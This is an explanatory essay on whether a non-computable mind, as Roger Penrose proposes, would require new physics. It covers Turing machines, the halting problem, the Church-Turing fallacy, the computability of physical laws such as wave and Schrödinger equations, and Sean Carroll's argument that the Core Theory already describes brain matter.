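# Would a non-computable mind overturn physics and computer science?

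## What does it mean to say that a mind is not computable?

The claim that the mind is not computable means that human thought, or the brain behind it, does something that no computer program could reproduce, even with unlimited time and memory. Its best-known defender is the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who wrote *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In a summary of the book, Penrose (1990) argued that conscious thinking does not follow an algorithm (a step-by-step mechanical procedure), so a computer cannot properly simulate everything the brain does. He also argued that physics needs a new theory to explain how the brain can think this way. He conceded that most philosophers, physicists, psychologists and neuroscientists think known physics already covers whatever matters to the mind.

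Logicians gave "computable" an exact meaning in the 1930s, before electronic computers existed. People arguing about minds often go wrong when they stop using the word in that sense.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936, the English mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine. It has a finite program and an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and its program determines what it does next from that state and what is on the current square. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, lists six basic operations: moving the tape one square left, moving it one square right, reading a symbol, writing a symbol, changing state and halting. A simple machine can add one to a number written as a row of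 strokes. It starts at the left end and moves along the row until it reaches a blank square, where it writes a stroke and halts.

Turing also showed that a single machine can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. A universal Turing machine takes a description of another machine as part of its input and carries out that machine's program step by step. Ordinary digital computers are universal in the same sense, except that their memory is finite.

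A function pairs every input with exactly one output, and it is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input. Any finite list of questions has computable answers, because a program can store them, so only a function with infinitely many inputs can be non-computable. A physical process is computable if some Turing machine can simulate it to any chosen accuracy.

Most functions on the whole numbers are not computable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can put all programs in a numbered list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that no such list can hold all the functions on the whole numbers, because there are vastly more functions than programs.

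That counting argument doesn't give an example of a non-computable function. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops. Suppose a program checks the even numbers above two in turn and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture in number theory is false, and if it is still running after a year, we still don't know whether it will ever stop.

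Suppose some program H solves the halting problem, so that given the text of any program and any input, it correctly prints "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then write a second program, D, that contains H. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out what P does when its input is its own text. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop; if H prints "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it stops only if H printed "runs for ever" about it, and runs for ever only if H printed "stops". H is wrong in either case, and since H could have been any program, no program solves the halting problem.

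According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the halting problem originated with the American logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, though many textbooks credit it to Turing. More importantly, the entry points out that the halting theorem is about Turing machines and does not by itself exclude another kind of machine that gets every answer right. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* (Potgieter, 2004) suggests that every reasonable model of computation has a halting problem of its own. If so, such a machine would still have limits.

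### A thesis about clerks and a thesis about matter

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did arithmetic by rote, and thousands of them worked in business, government and research. Turing designed his machine as an idealised version of one, and later wrote that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The rules must consist of finitely many exact instructions and lead to the result in finitely many steps. A person must be able to carry them out with only paper and pencil, and without insight or ingenuity. Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, independently reached an equivalent thesis without mentioning machines.

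The evidence for this thesis is very good. Several very different-looking definitions of rule-following calculation pick out exactly the same functions, and nobody has produced a convincing counterexample. Turing also argued from the limits of the clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance and has only a finite number of states of mind that matter to the task. He did not regard any of this as mathematical proof, and he said of a closely related thesis that propaganda was "more appropriate to it than proof".

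In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram separately proposed a far broader thesis. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) formulates it as the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. The literature calls this the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis or the physical Church-Turing thesis, but "physical computability thesis" is less likely to mislead, since no surviving text shows that Turing or Church believed it. The thesis allows for error because physics treats positions and voltages as continuous quantities, and a machine that works with finite strings of symbols cannot hold most such values exactly.

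The thesis about clerks does not imply the thesis about matter. A standard example is a Turing machine that speeds up as it works. Its first step takes one minute, its second half a minute, its third a quarter, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To determine whether a given program halts, the machine writes "0" in an answer square and then runs the program. If the program stops, the machine goes back and replaces the "0" with "1"; otherwise the "0" stays. After two minutes the square holds the right answer. This would be hypercomputation, which means computing a function that no ordinary Turing machine can compute. The Church-Turing thesis would still be true, because it concerns only what a clerk with a pencil can compute, and the machine would not change that.

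Nobody has shown how to build such a machine, but its description contains no contradiction, so if anything rules it out, it is physics rather than logic. Turing's student Robin Gandy proved that machines of a certain broad kind compute only computable functions, though he had to assume some physics. Copeland and Shagrir know of "not a shred of evidence" that the universe violates even a stronger version of the physical thesis than the one above, but they still think it premature to assert that version. Some philosophers object to Copeland's narrow reading of the Church-Turing thesis and suspect that he adopted it to leave room for hypercomputers. Their objection is about which claim should be called the Church-Turing thesis. A claim about clerks and a claim about all physical systems need different evidence, whatever they are called.

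### The Church-Turing fallacy

John Searle, an American philosopher known for attacking the idea that minds are programs, moved from one claim to the other in a single sentence. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he asked whether a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain, and thought the answer was obviously yes. He reasoned that, by Church's thesis, a computer can simulate anything that has a precise enough description as a set of steps. The brain has some such description, he argued, so "it follows trivially" that a computer can simulate it, just as computers simulate the weather or the New York stock market.

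Church's thesis covers steps that a clerk could carry out by rote. Searle's version covers any steps that somebody can describe precisely, and it is false because the halting function has a precise description but no Turing machine can compute it. Copeland makes the same point with an imagined device that Turing introduced in 1938, a Turing machine with access to an oracle, which answers questions no Turing machine can answer. The device follows a finite program through a definite series of steps, so Searle's version implies that an ordinary Turing machine could simulate it and thereby solve the halting problem.

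Copeland named this mistake the Church-Turing fallacy. Piccinini (2007) adopted the name in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* and traced the error to a 1951 remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which may be its earliest instance. Piccinini's other examples include the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote that a standard computer with enough time and memory can compute any "rule-governed" function. The fallacy also appears outside philosophy journals. In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, a blog post on whether the brain is a computer, the mathematician Elwes stated the thesis as covering computation "by any means whatsoever", and supported it by noting that neural networks, cellular automata and even quantum computers all obey it. People already know how to describe those systems with computable rules. The dispute is over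 whether the brain can be described that way too, and Elwes left open the possibility that it cannot.

Searle's conclusion may well be true, and there is a valid argument for it. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the physical computability thesis holds, a Turing machine can simulate it. But that thesis is an empirical claim about the laws of nature, which no theorem of the 1930s establishes. Penrose made this point in reply to Searle, arguing that even if a brain obeys well-defined mathematical laws, those laws need not be computable.

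Even a sound argument of this kind would not show that the brain *is* a computer, because the same premise applies to hurricanes and the digestion of pizza, which people don't normally regard as calculations. Piccinini makes this point against those who want to explain thought as computation, since a property that brains share with every other physical object cannot explain what is special about brains.

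### Five claims under one name

People who say that the mind is "not computable" may mean any of five things. They may mean that humans compute a function no Turing machine can compute, or that no Turing machine can simulate the brain's dynamics. They may mean only that a simulation would take too long, or that nobody can predict what a person will do. Or they may mean that a perfect simulation of a brain would not be conscious.

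A mathematician would compute a non-computable function if, given any program and enough time, they could always work out correctly whether it stops. A finite number of correct answers would not be enough, because any finite list of answers is computable. The claim has to be about what the person could do with an unlimited supply of cases. Penrose does not make this claim. Copeland reports that Penrose denies that mathematicians follow any algorithm they could know to be sound, but adds that this need not enable them to solve every instance of the halting problem.

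The claim about dynamics is directly about physics. Penrose, for example, proposes that gravity makes quantum superpositions (states that combine several possibilities at once) collapse by themselves in a way no computer could reproduce, and that brains make use of this. If people did compute a non-computable function with their brains, the brain's dynamics would have to be non-computable too, because otherwise a computer could simulate the brain accurately enough to get the same answers. But a system can have non-computable dynamics without computing a non-computable function. As far as anyone can tell, atoms in a radioactive sample decay at random, and an endless record of the decays would almost certainly be a sequence that no Turing machine could generate, though nobody can use the sample to work out the values of a chosen function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,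 a machine with a random element does more than a Turing machine without computing more.

Whether a function is computable doesn't depend on how long it takes to compute. For example, a truth table tests whether a formula of elementary logic is true under all circumstances, using one row for each way of making its variables true or false. Three variables need eight rows, but three hundred need 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever finish that table, but the method is mechanical, so the function is computable. Somebody who thinks the brain is too intricate to simulate in practice is likewise making a claim about practical limits, not computability. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts fourteen objections to the idea that digital systems could be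 conscious, and lists "beyond Turing computability" and excessive complexity as separate entries.

Unpredictability is easy to confuse with non-computability because small errors make long-range forecasts of chaotic systems fail. If a number *x* between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4*x*(1 − *x*), a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so a mistake in the tenth decimal place ruins the forecast after about 33 steps. The forecast fails because the starting value was measured imperfectly. A program that starts from exactly 0.3 can calculate every later value exactly. Piccinini notes that simulations of chaotic physical systems soon diverge from observation. This is a serious obstacle to predicting what a particular brain will do next Tuesday, but it does not show that the brain's dynamics are non-computable. Turing machines can also be hard to predict, even though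 their steps are computable. A universal machine can reproduce any of them step by step, but no general method determines whether a given one will ever stop.

Searle is the clearest example of someone who holds that a perfect simulation would not be conscious. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for having a mind, but in the same lecture he insists that a computer can simulate the brain. He therefore rejects computational functionalism, the view that having a mind depends only on carrying out the right computations, while accepting that the brain is computable. These positions are consistent, and a critic of conscious AI who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue or a particular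 physical structure can hold both. Campero and colleagues accordingly place objections about input and output, which include non-computability, at a different level from objections about biology and physical make-up.

### Who has made the strong claim, and what hangs on it

The strong claim, which is the one that interests physicists and computer scientists, is that no Turing machine can compute human thought or the brain's dynamics. Few prominent thinkers have defended it outright. The logician Kurt Gödel leaned towards the view that the mind surpasses any machine but did not think he had proved it, and he speculated about methods of reasoning that would be systematic without being mechanical. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves that the mind is not a machine. Penrose developed that argument and added a physical theory to it, so physicists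 and neuroscientists have replied to his version as well as logicians.

Penrose's version has consequences that are observable in principle. He holds that computation cannot properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness, so there should be things people do that no program will ever match. Searle's position has no such consequences, because he thinks a simulated brain could behave exactly like a real one and still understand nothing. If Penrose is right, physics is also missing a law that affects ordinary matter in the brain, not only black holes or the first instants of the universe. A conscious device would still be possible, but it would have to use the missing physics, and Penrose would not call it a computer.

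*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes the moral risks of misjudging whether an AI system is conscious. People may divert resources and rights to something that feels nothing, or create beings that can suffer and treat them as tools. If consciousness needs a non-computable process, as Penrose believes, no digital computer can suffer, however well it talks. Evidence that the brain is computable would remove that reassurance, but it would not answer Searle's objection.

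## Are the known laws of physics computable?

A brain is a physical object, so if the laws of physics are computable, brains are too. Most of those laws are differential equations, which describe how quantities change smoothly over time. A Turing machine works on symbols in separate steps, so mathematicians need to define what it means for one to compute a smooth quantity. *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (Kawamura, 2010) uses a definition that dates back to the 1950s. The machine can read the input to as many binary digits as it needs, and it must return the output to within 2<sup>−m</sup> for any whole number *m* that the user picks.

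### Following a smooth law in small steps

A cup of tea cools at a rate proportional to how much hotter it is than the room. Let *y* be that temperature difference as a fraction of its starting value, and choose the unit of time so that the law is d*y*/d*t* = −*y*. After one unit of time, *y* is exactly 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places.

A computer can get there by Euler's method. It divides the time into steps of length *h* and treats the rate of cooling as constant during each step, so that every step multiplies *y* by 1 − *h*. With ten steps the result is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, which is a little too low because the tea really cools more slowly towards the end of each step than at its beginning. Shorter steps do better:

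| Step *h* | Computed value | Actual error | Guaranteed limit, *h*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34868 | 0.01920 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.36603 | 0.00185 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.36770 | 0.00018 | 0.0005 |

The limit in the last column comes from bounding the error added at each step. In one step the true law multiplies *y* by e<sup>−h</sup> and the program multiplies it by 1 − *h*. These factors differ by at most *h*²/2, and *y* is never more than 1, so each step adds at most *h*²/2 of new error. Any error from earlier steps shrinks, because the program multiplies it by 1 − *h* as well. There are 1/*h* steps, so the total error is at most *h*/2.

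Someone who wants an answer correct to a millionth can therefore choose a step of a millionth before starting, without knowing the right answer. That guarantees an error of at most half a millionth. Rounding every step to thirteen decimal places adds less than a ten-millionth to that error.

The same reasoning covers a large class of equations. Suppose a law has the form d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*t*, *y*), and changing *y* by some amount never changes *g* by more than *Z* times that amount, for a fixed number *Z*. This Lipschitz condition guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution for each starting value. The gap between two solutions grows by a factor of at most e<sup>Zt</sup> in time *t*. If *M* is the largest size of the second derivative of *y*, the error of Euler's method after time *T* is at most (*Mh*/2*Z*)(e<sup>ZT</sup> − 1). The exponential factor can be enormous, especially in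 chaotic systems, but it doesn't depend on *h*, so a small enough *h* still brings the error below any chosen limit.

Such a calculation may take far too long to be useful. Kawamura proved that even when *g* is easy to compute and satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the solution, though computable, can be as hard to compute as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time.

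An equation with more than one solution may have no computable solution. The solutions can be computable, as with d*y*/d*t* = 3*y*<sup>2/3</sup>, which allows both *y* = 0 for ever and *y* = *t*³ if *y* starts at zero. But according to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an equation in 1979 with a computable right-hand side and many solutions, none of them computable. Such an equation doesn't determine what happens next, so it is a poor candidate for a deterministic law of nature. The survey reports that if the solution is unique, it is computable, though there may be no way to compute how long it lasts before it goes to infinity.

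### Planets, fields and wave functions

Newton's laws for a set of planets are equations of this kind, with three coordinates and three velocities for each planet. The Lipschitz condition fails only where two point masses meet, because the gravitational force between them grows without limit. As long as the planets stay at least some known distance apart, a program can compute their motion to any accuracy over any finite time.

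Electromagnetism is harder because a field has a value at every point in space. A program can store the field at the points of a grid and step those values forward, but this requires a known limit on how much the field can vary between neighbouring points. *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) proves that solutions are computable for symmetric hyperbolic systems, a class that includes Maxwell's equations. The proof assumes known limits on the derivatives of the starting data, and boundaries that, roughly speaking, feed no energy into the system.

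In quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation governs a wave function, which assigns a complex number to every possible arrangement of the particles. The squared size of that number gives the probability of finding the particles in that arrangement. Simulating a quantum system therefore means computing probabilities. Penrose (2012) points out in *Foreword to A Computable Universe* that even an exact solution would not let us predict which outcome will occur. Whether this kind of chance counts against the physical computability thesis is a separate dispute.

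*Non-computable waves* (Weihrauch, 2000) reports Ning Zhong's proof that the wave function of a single particle is computable. The proof measures the distance between two wave functions by the average squared difference between them. *Computing solutions of Schrödinger equations on unbounded domains* (Becker and Hansen, 2020) reaches what looks like the opposite result for a particle in infinite space. It proves that no algorithm can compute the particle's later state, even within a small region and with no forces acting, from the values of the starting wave function at individual points.

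A program can check only finitely many points before it answers, so it can miss part of the wave that lies far away or in a narrow spike between those points. By the time in question, that part may have spread into the region of interest. Becker and Hansen also proved that an algorithm exists if the program has suitable limits on how rough the wave function and the forces are and on how quickly the wave fades with distance. From those limits, the program can calculate the size of a box outside which the wave has a negligible effect. The two results are consistent because they assume the program has different information about the starting state.

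Describing 300 particles that each have two possible states takes 2<sup>300</sup> complex numbers, far too many for any computer to store. But that number is finite, and Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, builds a general argument on this fact. If quantum mechanics underlies everything, a quantum computer can simulate any physical system, and an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. Fox concludes that no physical process computes a function that a Turing machine cannot. The argument assumes that one quantum computer can simulate every quantum system, which physicists have not established for all of particle physics or for gravity.

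### Gandy's theorem

In 1980 Gandy tried to derive computability from a few general facts about machines, without relying on any particular equation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered discrete, deterministic machines whose parts have a minimum size and come in a limited number of kinds, and whose signals have a maximum speed. He also assumed that causes are local, so that what happens to a part in one step depends only on its surroundings. He stated these assumptions as four axioms in the language of set theory and proved that any machine that satisfies them computes only computable functions.

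The proof can be illustrated with a machine whose parts are all at least a millimetre across and whose signals travel at most a centimetre per step. Only parts within a centimetre of a given part can affect it during a step. A limited number of parts fit into that space, and because the machine is discrete and has few kinds of part, they can be arranged in only finitely many ways. A finite table can therefore list what happens next in every case. A Turing machine can visit the parts one by one, look up each neighbourhood in the table and write down the part's new state, even if the real parts all change at once.

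Gandy's conclusion depends on his assumptions. He pointed out that Newtonian mechanics allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, and that his conclusion might not hold for machines built with them. E. B. Davies described a computer that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which does the same, and so on, so that the whole series finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Newton's laws appear to permit this, but it can't be done with real matter, because atoms limit how small the copies can be.

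Gandy's theorem does not cover continuous systems, which he called analogue machines, and he never published a companion argument for them. It also excludes random processes, some machines whose parts work without a common clock, and certain hypothetical computers that exploit the slowing of time near black holes. These last computers are discrete and deterministic in the ordinary sense but break Gandy's axioms. The voltages in a nerve cell vary continuously, at least in the usual models, so the theorem does not apply directly to a brain. It does show that a discrete machine needs something fairly exotic to compute a non-computable function.

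### A wave with a non-computable height

The best-known apparent counterexample involves ordinary waves. In *The wave equation with computable initial data*, Pour-El and Richards (1981) proved that a wave in three dimensions can start from a computable shape and develop into one that is not computable. They used the standard equation for sound and light, which has only one solution for the given starting data. Pour-El and Zhong later constructed a case in which the solution is not computable anywhere.

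This does not happen to a wave on a string. If the string starts at rest with the shape *f*, its height at position *x* and time *t* is the average of *f*(*x* + *t*) and *f*(*x* − *t*), taking the wave speed as 1. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) uses this classical formula to show that the one-dimensional solution is computable. In three dimensions, the height at a point is the average of *f* over the sphere of radius *t* around it, plus *t* times the average outward slope of *f* on that sphere.

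The slope causes the trouble, because a function can be computable even when its slope is not. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) gives the calculation of first derivatives as an important example of a problem that Turing machines cannot solve. A ripple a thousandth of a millimetre high can be arbitrarily steep if it is narrow enough, so someone can know a shape very accurately and still know nothing about how steep it is.

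A simplified construction encodes the halting problem in such ripples. It numbers all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a fixed input. If program *n* stops at step *k*, the construction adds to the starting wave, near the sphere of radius 1, a ripple of the form 2<sup>−n</sup> × 2<sup>−k</sup> sin(2<sup>k</sup>(*r* − 1)), where *r* is the distance from the centre. If program *n* never stops, the construction adds nothing.

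The starting shape is computable. A computer can find it to within 2<sup>−m</sup> by running the first *m* programs for *m* steps each and adding the ripples for those that have stopped. The missing ripples together are too low to matter. But the ripple for program *n*, however low, has height zero and a slope of exactly 2<sup>−n</sup> at *r* = 1. So at time 1 the height of the wave at the centre is the sum of 2<sup>−n</sup> over all the programs that ever stop. The *n*th binary digit of that number is 1 if program *n* stops and 0 if it does not, so anyone who could compute the height to any desired accuracy could solve the halting problem.

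Pour-El and Richards also proved a general theorem, which *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* describes. Under mild technical conditions, a linear process turns every computable input into a computable output if and only if it is bounded, meaning that a small change in the input causes at most a proportionately small change in the output. If the size of a change is measured by its greatest height, wave propagation in three dimensions is not bounded, because a very low but steep ripple can focus into a tall peak.

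Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, proved that a Turing machine can compute the solution to the wave equation if it receives the slopes of the starting wave as well as its heights. The solution is also computable when two waves count as close only if both their heights and their slopes agree well on average (in the terms of the proof, on Sobolev spaces). This standard is natural in physics because a wave's energy depends on its slopes. These results don't cover the starting wave of Pour-El and Richards, because its slopes are not computable.

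Weihrauch went on to ask whether anybody could use their wave to build a computer that beats a Turing machine. To prepare the wave exactly, an experimenter would have to fix infinitely many of its properties, but measurement can guarantee only finitely many. The experimenter could instead prepare a series of waves whose heights approach the right ones, but the results at time 1 need not converge. If the slopes also approached the right ones, the results would converge to the non-computable wave. However, no program can list those slopes, so the experimenter would already need the non-computable information that the device was meant to supply. Weihrauch thought such a machine was very unlikely to be possible, but admitted that it is unclear how much one must say to show that an experiment is impossible.

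The structure of matter is another reason for doubt, because the construction needs ripples of unlimited fineness, and sound in air cannot have ripples finer than the spacing between molecules. If there is a smallest ripple, only programs that stop within some fixed number of steps contribute, and a computer can find those by running each program for that many steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether the starting conditions are physically possible. The theorem shows that the wave equation does not always turn computable data into computable results, but it gives little reason to expect a non-computable wave in a laboratory or a brain.

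### The spectral gap of an infinite material

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can solve the spectral gap problem. The problem is to determine whether a quantum material is "gapped" or "gapless", given a description of how its neighbouring particles interact. A material is gapped if there is a definite jump between its lowest possible energy and the next energy level, and gapless if the possible energies continue upwards from the lowest without a break. The difference has a large effect on how the material behaves.

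According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cubitt and colleagues proved this by encoding the halting problem in the interactions, so that whether the material is gapped or gapless depends on whether a chosen program stops. The description of the interactions is computable, so the difficulty does not come from non-computable numbers in the input. It does not come from steep ripples either.

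The question is undecidable because the material is infinite. For a block of a hundred particles, or a billion, the possible energies are solutions of a finite problem in algebra, and a computer can find them to any accuracy. But whether the infinite material has a gap depends on what happens as the block grows without end. A researcher who computes larger and larger blocks is like someone watching a program that has not stopped yet. The pattern so far may change at a larger size, and no program can work out in every case a size beyond which it will not change. If one could, a computer could settle the question by simulating a block of that size, and so solve the halting problem.

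This kind of non-computability also occurs in far simpler systems. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* calls it "routine", because people have designed Turing machines made of colliding billiard balls. A computer can work out where all the balls are at any given time, but no general method can determine whether such a machine will ever stop. Copeland and Shagrir therefore distinguish the claim that a computer can simulate every finite system from the stronger claim that it can answer every physical question about every system. The spectral gap may be a counterexample to the stronger claim, though Cubitt and colleagues say they do not yet know whether their result extends from the artificial models in their proof to more natural ones. A brain has a finite number of particles and a finite lifetime, so the result does not show that anything in the brain cannot be simulated.

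### Particle physics and gravity

The Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity, is a deeper theory than the Schrödinger equation for a fixed set of particles. It is a quantum field theory, in which particles are disturbances in fields that fill space. To simulate such a theory, physicists replace continuous space and time with a lattice of points, then shrink the spacing. This works very well for the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, but *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026) states that "we do not know how to simulate" the Standard Model as a whole.

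The obstacle is the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactivity. Matter particles such as electrons and quarks, called fermions, come in left-handed and right-handed forms. The weak force treats the two forms differently, and physicists call such a theory chiral. On a lattice, the simplest way to measure the slope of a field at a point is to compare its values at the two neighbouring points. A wave that alternates between up and down from each point to the next has the same value at both neighbours, so its slope appears to be zero. The program then treats this jagged wave as a smooth one, and an extra particle of the opposite handedness appears on the lattice.

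The Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem makes this problem hard to avoid with a cleverer formula. Under mild assumptions, fermions on a lattice always come in such mirror-image pairs, and a chiral theory, which treats left and right differently, cannot have them. Researchers found a way round the theorem for a simpler class of chiral theories, but *Gauge field flow for chiral gauge theories on a disk boundary* (2026) notes that extending it to the more complicated class that includes the Standard Model remained an unsolved problem.

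That changed in October 2026, when *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026) presented a lattice definition that covers the Standard Model. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* credits Craig with an AI-assisted proof that extends the earlier construction in this way. But in November, *Chiral Gauge Theory on a Computer* (2026) still listed finding a formulation suited to numerical work as an important problem. To match the cooling tea example, physicists would also need a computable limit on how far the lattice results can be from the continuous theory at each spacing. A lattice definition alone does not provide that limit.

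None of this is evidence that particles do anything non-computable. Physicists had trouble writing the theory in a form that a computer could use, but that doesn't prove no such form exists. The trouble is also confined to chiral forces. Electromagnetism, which governs chemistry and the electrical activity of nerves, is not chiral, because it acts on left-handed and right-handed electrons alike.

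The position is less clear for gravity. Penrose notes that computer calculations using Einstein's equations match the observed motions of pairs of neutron stars with extraordinary precision. But there is no accepted theory that combines gravity and quantum mechanics, and until there is one, nobody can prove that its laws are computable. Fox expects that a correct theory of quantum gravity would not let any machine surpass a Turing machine, while Penrose expects new physics in this area to be non-computable.

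### Theorem, generalisation or open question?

For particular equations, mathematicians have proved that a Turing machine can compute what the law predicts to any accuracy, under stated conditions. The conditions matter, as the wave equation shows, but they are mostly limits on roughness and distance that ordinary matter seems to meet. Nobody has written down a proof that covers every molecule in a cell, so the computability of everyday matter as a whole is a generalisation, well supported by those theorems and a long record of successful simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that how good a simulation can be in practice "varies from case to case", depending on the system, the method and the computing power available.

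No one has proved that the thesis holds for every finite physical system, and Copeland and Shagrir call this an open question. A proof would have to cover laws that physicists have not yet discovered.

Penrose grants that the deterministic equations of classical and quantum physics seem to be essentially computable, and concludes that the non-computability "must lie in hitherto undiscovered laws". He isn't fully convinced that ever finer approximations are good enough, particularly for chaotic systems, and he thinks the use of discrete steps to imitate continuous change deserves more study. But he does not base his argument on these doubts, or on the wave of Pour-El and Richards, which he mentions only in passing.

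## What would physics have to give up if the brain were not computable?

The undiscovered laws that Penrose has in mind would have to act on the matter inside a skull, and physicists already have a well-tested theory of that matter. This creates a difficulty that a short argument brings out:

1. A brain consists of ordinary matter, which means electrons, atomic nuclei and the forces between them.
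2. The Core Theory correctly describes how ordinary matter behaves at the energies that occur in brains.
3. The Core Theory is computable.
4. So a Turing machine can simulate a brain to any chosen accuracy, or compute the probabilities where the outcome is a matter of chance.

The Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak fields, which applies everywhere except near objects like black holes. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that it is the complete theory of everyday matter at the level of particles and forces. He is arguing against any new physics in daily life, computable or not, so his argument applies to much more than Penrose's proposal.

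Nobody has proved that the Core Theory as a whole is computable, but describing a brain takes only part of it. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, also from 2021, Carroll notes that quantum electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and light, covers all the physics relevant to human biology. That part doesn't have the lattice problem that the weak force causes. Someone who thinks the brain is non-computable must therefore usually say that the Core Theory fails inside it. They must also say that the new physics there is non-computable, because a new force with a computable law would leave the brain as computable as before.

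### Why an undiscovered force should have shown up already

Frank Wilczek, who gave the Core Theory its name, wrote in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that physicists have tested its equations far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry or biology requires. By Carroll's figures, colliders have confirmed the theory for collisions in which particles exchange up to 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts, while the bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts and no electrical or chemical reaction in a living thing involves as much as 100. The tests therefore reach energies a billion times higher than those of any electrical or chemical reaction in a brain.

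A theory might pass tests at high energies and still fail at low ones. Astronomers had to find out by observation where Newton's law of gravity breaks down, because the law doesn't specify its own limits. Carroll argues that the Core Theory is different because it is an effective field theory, a kind of theory that specifies the range in which it applies. Unknown physics at very high energies affects low energies in only two ways. It helps determine a few constants, such as the mass and charge of the electron, which experimenters measure anyway. It also adds terms to the equations, and these shrink as the energy falls. A term that becomes important at 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts is at least a billion times less important at 100 electronvolts.

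The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that any theory must look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, contains particles, and makes widely separated events independent. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

The Core Theory could also be incomplete because it leaves out a particle. Suppose an unknown particle X affects brains by colliding with electrons. In quantum field theory, a property called crossing symmetry ties the strength of that collision to the strength of the process in which an electron and its antiparticle turn into an X and an anti-X. A collider that smashes electrons into their antiparticles should therefore produce any particle that interacts with electrons.

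Physicists at the European laboratory CERN ran such a collider and measured how quickly the Z boson, a heavy and short-lived particle, decays. The more kinds of light particle it can decay into, the faster it decays. The measured rate corresponds to 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, and three kinds are known. This rules out an unknown particle that has less than half the Z boson's mass and interacts with matter as strongly as a neutrino does. Even neutrinos interact too rarely to affect how a neuron works. About 10<sup>21</sup> of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with an atom.

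Particles too heavy for present colliders to produce could have escaped this search, but they would have to be rare, because otherwise their total mass would exceed that of the dark matter astronomers infer. For a particle with a mass of 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts, Carroll's limit works out at three per litre, or about four in a brain at any one time.

A new force could also be too weak to detect between two particles but add up over many, as gravity does. Experimenters have looked for such forces by measuring the pull between objects of different chemical composition. At distances of a millimetre or more, any new force must be at least a thousand times weaker than gravity. At a thousandth of a millimetre, which is smaller than a cell, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but it would still be 10<sup>27</sup> times weaker than electromagnetism.

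All this is strong evidence against new ingredients that obey quantum field theory. Carroll does not consider it proof and lists possible exceptions, including a force that depends on how particles are arranged. The same electrons, protons and neutrons might produce the force when they form a brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. Colliders study a few particles at a time, so they have not ruled out a law that appears only when about 10<sup>27</sup> particles form an elaborate structure. Carroll knows of no careful study of the idea.

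Physics would have to give up locality, the principle that a field at one point responds only to the fields at that same point. There is no physical reason to expect this principle to fail in a brain, which is "practically empty space" by the standards of particle physics. Carroll divides the brain into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in particle physics, and finds less than one particle per 100,000 cubes.

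### Is quantum measurement a gap in the theory?

Carroll's list of loopholes also includes quantum measurement, which has attracted far more interest. In the Core Theory, as in every quantum theory, chance enters only through the Born rule, which gives the probability of each result of measuring a quantum state. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement and what happens during one. Carroll accepts that this is unsettled, but points out that several purely physical answers exist and that the Born rule has passed its experimental tests so far.

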